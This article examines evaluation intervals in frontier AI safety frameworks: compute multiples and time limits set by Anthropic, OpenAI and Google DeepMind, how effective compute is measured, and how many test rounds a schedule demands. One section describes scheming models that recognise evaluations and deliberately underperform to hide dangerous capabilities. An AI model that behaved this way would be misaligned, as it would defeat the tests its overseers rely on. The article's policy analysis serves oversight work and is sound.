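# Evaluation intervals in frontier AI safety frameworks: what they cost and whether they could be shorter

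## Evaluation intervals and the idea of scaling in small steps

An evaluation interval is the growth in computing power, or the length of time, that an AI developer allows between one set of safety tests on its models and the next. Intervals of this kind appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve frameworks contained some commitment about when or how often testing happens. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; it also introduced the idea behind the frameworks.)

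A developer that promises to test its models after each set amount of growth divides that growth into steps, even if that was not its aim. For people who worry that a future model might deceive its developers, there is a case for increasing the scale of models only a little at a time, and a testing schedule resembles that policy, at least on paper.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

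A frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, is trained in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected material and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but much more labour. According to the same report, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, rather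 than from larger models alone.

Through both stages, training keeps adjusting the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that make it up. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, notes that companies commonly save one partway through a run to see how training is going. A checkpoint is a working model, so testers can evaluate it. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports results for checkpoints from a single stretch of a language model's training. On MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, accuracy rose from 65.68% at step 12,288 to 67.02% at step 16,800. Such comparisons hold only if the test conditions stay the same, which matters for a gain of little more than one point. Scores shift with the format of the prompts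 and even with the software, a problem that *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes for checkpoints in reinforcement learning.

MMLU tests general knowledge, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. Biological weapons are a common example. One way to test for this is an uplift trial, in which evaluators recruit people with roughly the expertise of the attackers they fear, give the model to only one of two groups, and compare how far each group gets. Anthropic (2023) sketched this design in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. METR reports that the company later ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside a biology benchmark and a test of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

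Such a test measures what a model could do if it tried, not whether it would try. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who helped draft its policy, made this distinction in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that careful engineering could make tests of ability reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to test reliably for what a model would choose to do. Even tests of ability need elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through fine-tuning, tools or better prompts. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may fail the test and still have the knowledge. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that someone with the weights could almost certainly train such refusals away for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

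One complete set of these evaluations on one model, from the first test to the decision, is an evaluation round.

### If-then commitments and the need to test repeatedly

Under the frameworks, if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer must delay if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example starts from a capability threshold (he calls it a tripwire), the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very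 unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

Part of the attraction was political. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, argued that people who expect catastrophe and people who think the worry is premature could accept the same rule, since development stops if the dangerous abilities appear and continues if they do not. The rule depends entirely on the tests, and METR included the proviso "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". It admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constantly sounding false alarms.

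Anthropic, the first company to adopt the "then", has since loosened it. In February 2026 it replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The company reasoned that restraint by one developer does little good if the others carry on and take the lead. Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge had an escape clause, so it was less firm than many people thought. The new version keeps the testing, and Anthropic now promises a report on the overall risk from its models every few months, but it no longer promises to stop if the report is bad.

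An if-then rule works only if the developer knows whether its condition has been met. Suppose a developer tests only at the end of a three-month training run, and the model crosses a threshold after the first month. For the next two months, the company unknowingly holds a dangerous model under security meant for a harmless one. Even before release, a thief may copy the weights, and further training may strengthen the dangerous ability. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues suggested assessments partway through training.

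Anthropic called the problem overshooting. In 2023 the company wrote that overshooting is hard to avoid because developers train models in discrete sizes, evaluating a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious evaluation will probably require fine-tuning, which takes a lot of time. Its answer was to test at regular intervals and to add a safety buffer by setting the warning level for evaluations below the level it considers dangerous.

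Anthropic expressed the interval in effective compute, which is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with older methods. If a company doubles the compute used in a training run and also finds a method that gets twice as much out of each unit, effective compute grows fourfold. Effective compute cannot be measured directly from the hardware, so Anthropic proposed estimating it from the models themselves, for instance from how well they predict text held back for testing.

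An interval set only in compute can miss some progress, because a model whose pre-training ended a year ago can still become more capable through fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools, which use little training compute. Several frameworks therefore also set a limit in months. Anthropic explained in a later version of its policy that it measured this progress in calendar time because it had no better measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades the policies, gave the technology company G42 half marks for evaluation frequency because its framework had a time limit but no link to effective compute. The reviewers also wanted G42 to state that the time limit was meant to catch improvements after training.

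### Why some people want small steps

Incremental scaling means increasing a model's scale in small steps and taking each step only after someone has examined the evidence from the last. Anderljung and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023, suggesting that safety standards for frontier models might rule out large jumps in capability. They suggested that a standard could define a jump as a multiple of the computing power used for the most compute-intensive model "known to be safe", with an allowance for more efficient algorithms. This is very close to an interval in effective compute, though its purpose is slightly different. Anthropic said its interval was meant to limit overshoot past a threshold it had already defined, whereas a rule against large jumps would also give some protection against capabilities for which nobody has written a threshold.

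Small steps appeal most to people who worry about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its developers while pursuing them. METR uses the related term "deceptive alignment" for a model that appears to share its developers' objectives when they are watching but secretly pursues its own, and notes that some frameworks cover it. Scheming is especially hard to handle with an if-then rule because it makes the tests unreliable. A model that recognises an evaluation and has a reason to look harmless can deliberately underperform, and the tests then don't show that the "if" condition has been met. Anthropic allowed for this in its first policy, writing that a misaligned model two levels above those of the time might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities under certain testing regimes.

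The argument for small steps is that they let a developer find scheming while the model is still too weak to fool anyone for long. Successful scheming takes several abilities at once, since the model has to notice that it is in a test, work out what the testers are looking for and keep up the pretence across many different tasks. If these abilities grow gradually with scale, there is some range of scale in which a model has them only in part, so that it fails to recognise some tests, or tries to mislead and does it badly. A developer that moves in small steps will probably train and examine a model in that range, whereas one that makes a big jump may go straight from a model that cannot deceive to one that deceives well.

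Hubinger's account of when to trust evaluations fits this picture, although he was defending frameworks in general. While models are weak, he argued, tests of ability can provide almost all the assurance developers need, because a model that could not seize control even if it tried is safe whatever its intentions. At some later point, developers will also need evidence about what is going on inside the model, of a kind that nobody could supply when he wrote. The danger, on this view, is that they pass that point without noticing, and short steps make this less likely.

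All of this assumes that the relevant abilities improve smoothly as effective compute grows, which nobody has shown. A small increase in compute might bring a large jump in one ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The testers also have to be measuring the right thing. Hubinger expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so that a test for almost any of them would give warning of the rest, and he thought researchers could check whether the correlation holds. A commenter on his essay objected that a suite of tests covers the problems people have already thought of, and that evidence is also needed about the ones they haven't.

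Some of the early signs have already appeared. The same report finds that since January 2025 it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected. Researchers noticed this while models, as the report judged, still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Scaling in small steps is meant to allow this kind of early detection. But a model's ability to recognise tests also makes every later round of testing somewhat less trustworthy, and a shorter interval would not fix that by itself.

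### Testing while training continues, and testing while it waits

The developer also has to decide what happens to the training run during testing. One option is to give the testers a checkpoint and keep training, in which case the results describe an earlier version of the model. In a hypothetical twelve-week run with a three-week round of testing, the model would train for another quarter of the run between the tested checkpoint and the end of the round. The safety buffer has to cover whatever ability the model gains in those weeks. Anthropic took this approach in 2023 and made its buffer larger than its evaluation interval for this reason.

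The alternative is to pause the run at the checkpoint until the result is in. The result then describes the model the developer currently has, and the next stretch of training depends on it. During the pause, many chips sit idle or switch to other work, and the finished model arrives later by about the length of the evaluation round. How much the developer loses depends on whether it has other useful work for the chips.

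Anthropic's first policy did not schedule stops in training for evaluations, but it required training to halt if an evaluation produced an alarming result before the matching safeguards were ready. Under a policy like that, testing delays training only when a result is alarming, though a single such result could delay it by months.

Scaling is strictly incremental only if training pauses until each evaluation is finished, since otherwise the next step begins before anyone has examined the last. A schedule that lets training continue can come close if the testers finish well before the run has grown by another full interval. If they take longer than that, untested steps accumulate.

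Anyone who has to set or judge such a schedule therefore has to ask what the intervals have cost and whether they could be shorter. Beth Barnes of METR wrote that one of the criticisms of scaling policies she would most welcome is the argument that fourfold growth in effective compute between evaluations is too much. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that higher levels of risk might warrant testing every time effective compute doubles. But shorter intervals mean more rounds of evaluation, and the cost of a round is hard to find out because developers disclose little about how they evaluate their most advanced models.

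## The intervals developers have written down, 2023 to 2026

Three leading companies specified how much a model's effective compute could increase before they tested it again. Anthropic set a fourfold increase in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a twofold increase that December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a sixfold increase in May 2024. When Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite of its policy, it listed as one of the policy's successes that both rivals had adopted somewhat similar standards within a few months.

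Anthropic doubled its time limit in October 2024 and kept that limit in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no multiple. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, as Williams and Freund describe.

| Date | Framework | What sets the timing | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
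| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Every 4x in effective compute, including during training, and every 3 months | "will conduct" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Any increase of more than 2x in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | "as often as needed" |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | Every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "aiming" |
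| October 2024 | Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | 4x in effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated improvements after pre-training | "routinely" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | A deployment that might reach a capability threshold; no multiple | "plausible chance" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0, per Williams and Freund | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | "requirement" |

### What the first frameworks promised

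The oldest and firmest wording is in version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which said the company "will conduct an evaluation" both after every fourfold jump in effective compute and every three months. The fourfold rule also applied during training. If a training run will end at ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, the rule requires the company to test the new model when it passes the fourfold mark, before the run finishes.

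It was less clear how much testing the company had to do at that point. Anthropic could run evaluations in stages of increasing difficulty and skip the harder stages if a model showed no warning signs in the easier ones. It gave the example of a simple multiple-choice test that a model would have to do well on before anyone ran the thorough evaluation. A round could be quite small as long as models stayed weak, so the promise to hold one every three months was less demanding than it sounds.

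Anthropic explained in its evaluation protocol why it wanted regular tests, but not why it chose four rather than three or five. If a model passed a threshold unnoticed during training, the company planned to carry out a post-mortem and then change the policy, for instance by testing more often.

OpenAI chose the shortest interval but worded it more loosely. It promised evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, and added that this "would include" any increase of more than 2x in effective compute. According to a more direct summary line quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

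Taken literally, "as often as needed" is stricter than the twofold multiple, because a model might change in a non-trivial way before its effective compute doubles. But OpenAI decides what counts as trivial, and nobody outside the company can check. It is easier to hold a company to a multiple, since outsiders can at least estimate how much compute goes into a model. A checkable rule still has a drawback that thezvi raised about the framework in general, which is that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can tick them all and still defeat their purpose.

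OpenAI set a schedule for reporting but no fixed number of months between tests. A dedicated team would send a monthly summary of the evidence to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board, any of whom could change how often it did so. In one hypothetical scenario where the team forecasts that a model will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk, the team also repeats the evaluations every month.

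Google DeepMind allowed the most growth between tests and used the weakest wording. In version 1.0 of its framework, it was "aiming" to evaluate its models every 6x in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress, so missing an interval would not break a commitment. Three months of fine-tuning progress is also harder to pin down than three calendar months, since it is unclear whether time without fine-tuning counts. Google DeepMind has since moved to versions 3 and 3.1, so the sixfold figure needs to be checked against the latest text before it is cited as a current rule.

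A fourfold increase in compute contains two doublings, and a sixfold increase contains about 2.6. A company that tested at every doubling would therefore run two rounds of tests for every one required by Anthropic's fourfold interval, if both companies measured effective compute in the same way.

### Why Anthropic went from three months to six

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy divided testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic defines this as either at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the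 policy, can order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

The comprehensive assessment is much more demanding. Anthropic must argue that it has identified the most likely and most serious ways the model could help cause a catastrophe, provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw them out. It must also forecast, informally, how the results will change before the next round. Any testing schedule assumes that nothing dangerous will emerge between rounds, and the forecast makes that assumption explicit. Anthropic should "ideally" finish all this within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable.

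Version 2 uses the same multiple as version 1.0 but defines effective compute slightly differently. The 2023 definition included improvements to fine-tuning as well as to pre-training. The later definition covers only pre-trained models and is based on how much more compute the older model would have needed to match the new one on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. Gains from fine-tuning now come under the six-month limit. If post-training alone greatly improved a model, the 2023 definition could have required an immediate test, whereas under the later one the test could wait until the six-month limit unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened. This difference matters more now that post-training accounts for a growing share of progress. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

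If an assessment puts a model just below a capability threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer may still limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards are ready. This resembles the idea, suggested in 2023, of testing at every doubling once the risks are higher, except that it now depends on one person's discretion.

Anthropic said the longer interval would allow better tests. It wrote that the three-month cadence had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" (quoted in Zach Stein-Perlman, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, 2024). Its policy updates page also said that its most recent round had finished three days late and that a six-month interval would "avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

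The company gave some support to this when it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques could easily underestimate a model, and a team with more time might have caught the problem. But adding a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning takes much less than three months, so haste may not fully explain the omission.

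### The dispute over "routinely"

Anthropic wrote that it would "routinely" test how far its models were from the thresholds, without saying how often. Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' commitments, objected to the word because the six-month condition only matters when someone carries out a preliminary assessment and notices that six months have passed. He would have preferred a plain promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, and he pointed out that the 2023 policy had been firmer.

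A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the new policy, replied in the comments that the objection made no sense to him. He thought Stein-Perlman had described the policy as promising a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, then complained that it should promise the same thing.

Stein-Perlman replied that if "routinely" means once every two months, Anthropic might run a preliminary assessment after five and a half months, find that neither condition holds, and not look again until seven and a half months, when it would begin the comprehensive assessment. He invited the company to say explicitly that it would hold a comprehensive assessment at least every six months until it changed the policy.

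Another commenter thought the new rule was meant to set when an assessment starts. The 2023 policy seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. That would make sense of the new rule, but it still doesn't commit Anthropic to completing an assessment every six months.

The example reads the text correctly, though a company is unlikely to behave that way. A company can tell that six months have passed without testing the model. Under version 2.2, the assessment should also ideally finish within about a month of the model meeting the condition, or by around month seven. The company in Stein-Perlman's example would have missed that date before it began the assessment. But "ideally" is not a commitment either, so the limit is still not binding.

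The vagueness seems more serious for the compute condition, which neither side discussed at length. A developer learns how a model performs on the automated tests only when it runs them, so if it runs them every two months and the model is improving quickly, the model may be well past the fourfold mark by the time anyone checks.

Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended to leave no more than six months between assessments, but he objected that wording like this made it harder to say what the company had clearly committed to. He also thought the policy would not be good enough if other companies adopted it. People who know the staff may be satisfied with their intentions, but regulators and rivals can judge the schedule only by its wording.

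He thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being. But once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, he expected to be uncomfortable with a company that could only say it had tested some model within the last six months. He would then want tests on the final model before its release. He acknowledged that such tests delay the release and give the company a reason to rush the testing.

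### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI moved its testing to the point of release and dropped the multiple. Since April 2025 its framework has applied to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold for which OpenAI has not already prepared safeguards. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, AI agents that substantially extend what its systems can do (even if only its own staff use them), and major changes to an existing model's availability, such as publishing its weights.

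Before deployment, each model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can then ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

OpenAI's framework covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI has to test an update to know whether it meets this condition, but the framework sets no schedule for that testing.

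The change is greatest for models that are still in training. Under the beta version, growth in effective compute was enough to require a test. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts are good, this avoids a lot of unnecessary work. But testing during training is also meant to catch models that have become more capable than anyone predicted, and OpenAI will probably miss those if it tests only when it has predicted danger.

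OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the new version, but the removal of the 2x trigger is not among them, so its reason for removing it is partly guesswork. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI did say that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", so it needed automated tests that could keep up.

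This is an argument for cheaper tests and is not, by itself, a reason to abandon a compute trigger. But it does point to a weakness of such triggers: a model can improve a great deal with little extra training. That weakness led Anthropic to pair its compute multiple with a time limit, which OpenAI's version 2 lacks.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic made the Risk Reports a "requirement", but the goals in its new safety roadmaps are "not hard commitments". According to Williams and Freund, the reports cover every model the company has released to the public. They cover internally deployed models only if Anthropic determines that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

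Anthropic's earlier time limits were also in the range of three to six months, but they applied to tests, while the current deadline applies to a document about several models. A Risk Report is in some ways more demanding than an evaluation round, because it must assess the safeguards and the overall risk as well as what a model can do. But Williams and Freund's description doesn't cover models that are still in training and not yet in use, so readers can't tell from the dates of Risk Reports whether Anthropic will test a half-trained model at a given point.

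A disclosure Anthropic made two weeks earlier may help explain why reports appealed to it. The company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a separate sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, running them more often adds less, and a company has more reason to write out its whole argument. Anthropic's best-known reason for the rewrite, competition, was about pausing development and not about test dates.

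The company has revised version 3 several times since. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, from 26 May, it adjusted its approach to "off-cycle updates" on the risks of individual models. Without such updates, readers could wait months for an assessment of an important model released just after a report. Anthropic's summaries of version 3.0 and its revisions contain nothing about a compute interval.

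### Other developers and the law

Most other developers have said something about timing (METR counted nine frameworks out of twelve that do), but a commitment about timing need not include a number. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed in its 2024 framework to test every three months, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. G42 set only a time limit, and reviewers marked it down for that.

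Lawmakers have not adopted a multiple. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks by the day they deploy a new frontier model. For models in internal use, they must send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. As in Anthropic's version 3.0, this schedule applies to reporting.

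The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to an evaluation interval. Developers that sign it agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to run lighter tests at "trigger points" during its life. They may define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, but must justify their choice. A developer could therefore write a fourfold or twofold compute interval into its framework, or choose trigger points unrelated to compute. Both the Californian and the European rules do use compute to determine which models they cover.

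OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. Models it covers go through automated evaluations before deployment. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but its account of how it assesses risk does not set an interval as a multiple of compute or a number of months.

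## Working out how many evaluation rounds a schedule demands

To schedule its next round from a multiple such as 4x, a testing team has to measure how fast effective compute is growing. This is hard because effective compute is hypothetical. It is the compute a developer would need to train a model as good as its new one using old methods, and no developer does that training.

### How to measure effective compute

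The usual approach is to train several models of different sizes with the old methods and plot how ability rises with training compute. Researchers then test the new model and use the curve to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same ability. Anson Ho illustrates this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Better methods move the curve to the left because they reach the same ability with less compute.

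"Ability" also has to be measured. In 2023, Anthropic suggested using success at predicting unseen text, which is measured by cross-entropy loss. Loss falls as the predictions improve. It is easy to measure and falls smoothly as compute grows, but Heim and Koessler (2024) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it may not reflect a model's effect on the real world. Tests of practical skills are more directly related to the danger, but their scores can jump suddenly and companies can game them.

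Two developers with the same model could therefore disagree about whether it had passed 4x because one measured loss and the other measured coding. Researchers also haven't agreed on when in a model's life to take the measurement or which prompting techniques to allow. Heim and Koessler concluded that companies could use effective compute to decide which checkpoints to test, but advised regulators against using it for now, partly because checking the figure may require proprietary information.

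The method also assumes that a better technique saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is sometimes badly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Ho reports their results, switching to the transformer was equivalent to having 6.3 times as much compute in runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as much in runs of 3 × 10^16. A developer that applied the gain from the smaller runs to the larger ones would understate effective compute by a factor of about four, which is a full evaluation interval. The error between two successive frontier models is probably smaller, because the switch to transformers was an unusually large change and these runs were tiny by current standards.

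### Reinforcement learning, inference and GPT-5

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until about September 2024. They then learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

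This makes any schedule based on raw compute unreliable. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes one, quadrupling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 104. If that improves the model as much as quadrupling pre-training would have, the model has advanced by a full 4x interval with only 3% more compute. Test loss may not reflect the change either, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers rather than for predicting the next word in existing text.

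For example, Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. If so, GPT-5 would fall earlier than GPT-4.5 on a schedule based on raw compute.

The size of the step in effective compute depends on how much ability a given increase in compute buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training compute with the equation

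C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, b stands for the quality of the methods, and k sets how much capability rises each time compute multiplies. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which had a single training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. A capability gain of ΔC is then worth a factor of exp(ΔC/k) in effective compute.

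GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. By this arithmetic, GPT-5 had about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5, or more than two 4x intervals. This estimate is very rough, because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families, which would put the increase anywhere from 16x to just over 100x, and none of the Llama models were reasoning models. But even a 16x increase would have required new tests.

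Inference compute, the computing a model does when someone uses it, makes the measure even more ambiguous. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't, so the same model has two values of effective compute. A developer can reasonably choose either setting but has to use the same one in every comparison. For dangerous capabilities, the higher-scoring setting seems safer.

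### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute grows because developers use more compute and because they get more out of each unit. The two yearly growth factors multiply.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about 4x a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates 5x a year for the largest runs. Training compute for the best models has grown more slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year. Epoch AI expected growth to pick up again once developers had learned to apply the new post-training methods to bigger models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI, though that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

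The other factor, progress in methods, is much less certain. The usual estimate is 3x a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues later estimated 6x, with a range from 1x to 50x. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about k, which is in the denominator of an exponent, so a small error in k causes a large error in the result. They got 4x a year using the Llama 2 models and 20x using the Llama 3.1 models, and couldn't explain the difference. When they followed only the models with the best methods at each date, their central estimate rose to 9x.

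The low estimate, about 1.6x a year, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes much of what developers improve. The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025, and gets 16x or 60x a year depending on how it averages the results.

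The 60x estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is shaky, because the yearly rates behind it range from about 2x to nearly 30,000x across capability levels. In the comments, a critic argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both and still got 44x by one method and 16x by the other. The critic withdrew that claim but maintained that the method was unreliable. The two then made nearly the same forecast for the following year, with the critic predicting a fall of about 13x.

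A more basic problem with using the 60x to set an evaluation interval is that it describes catching up, where a developer reaches a level that someone else has already reached and can learn from the earlier model, for instance by training on its outputs. A company at the frontier, comparing a new model with its own last one, has no better model to copy. The author's overall expectation for catch-up progress was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Ho's best guess for progress in general, including post-training, was 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and he admitted that the answer might change from one day to the next.

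A planner can also treat compute and methods together. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score of the best models was rising by 0.55 a year. Dividing that by k and taking the exponential gives effective compute growth of about 26x a year, or from 16x to 98x across the three Llama families. These growth rates are calculated from Ho and colleagues' figures and carry over all the uncertainty in k.

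### From multiples to months

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then after t months it has grown by G^(t/12). Setting this equal to the interval m and solving for t gives

t = 12 · ln(m) / ln(G)

Anthropic supplied a convenient value for G in July 2026, in version 3.4 of its policy. A footnote explains what it would mean for AI to double the rate of progress, using the example of a year in which compute grows 3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Two years' progress in one would be 9 × 9, or 81x. These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic doesn't present them as its actual growth rates.

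The months in the table are calculated from this formula. They assume smooth growth all year. They also assume that compute grows 3x a year, except in the row for doubled progress.

| Assumed progress in methods | Total growth a year | 2x takes | 4x takes | 6x takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, Anthropic's example | 9x | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 6x, central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 18x | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
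| 10x, best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 30x | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Doubled progress, Anthropic's example | 81x | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 60x, upper result from MIRI | 180x | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Estimates of growth rates differ widely, but this has a limited effect on interval length because the formula uses the logarithm of growth. The assumed progress in methods differs by a factor of 20 between the top and bottom rows, while a 4x interval shrinks only from 7.6 months to 3.2. Even a planner who is unsure of the growth rate can expect that a 4x interval will probably last three to eight months.

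The same formula tells a developer with both a multiple and a time limit which of them will come up first. A 4x interval lasts less than six months only if effective compute grows by more than 16x a year, since 4 × 4 = 16. To last less than three months, it needs growth of more than 256x a year. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, then, the three-month limit would have set the pace at almost any plausible rate of smooth growth, and doubling that limit in 2024 could halve the number of scheduled rounds even though the 4x stayed where it was. (The two limits covered somewhat different kinds of progress, so this is only approximately right.)

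*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grew by 100,000x to 1,000,000x from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Over that period, a 4x schedule would have required about eight to ten rounds of evaluation, and a 2x schedule about 17 to 20.

### A 100-day training run

A developer's effective compute rises steeply while a large model trains and more slowly between runs. Within a run, the early multiples go by very fast.

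A hypothetical training run lasts 100 days and ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. Its speed and methods don't change, so each day adds the same amount of effective compute. The example also assumes that testers can compare a partly trained model fairly with a finished one. That assumption is doubtful, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance might not scale linearly with compute partway through training.

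On day t, the model has 0.16t times the effective compute of the last tested model. It reaches 1x after just over six days, 4x on day 25 and 16x on day 100. The schedule below assumes that the developer also tests the finished model, even when the multiple doesn't require it.

| Interval | Days on which a round begins | Rounds | Share of the run's compute between the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
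| 6x | 37.5, 100 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 4x | 25, 100 | 2 | 75% |
| 2x | 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 4 | 50% |
| 1.5x | 9.4, 14.1, 21.1, 31.6, 47.5, 71.2, 100 | 7 | 29% |

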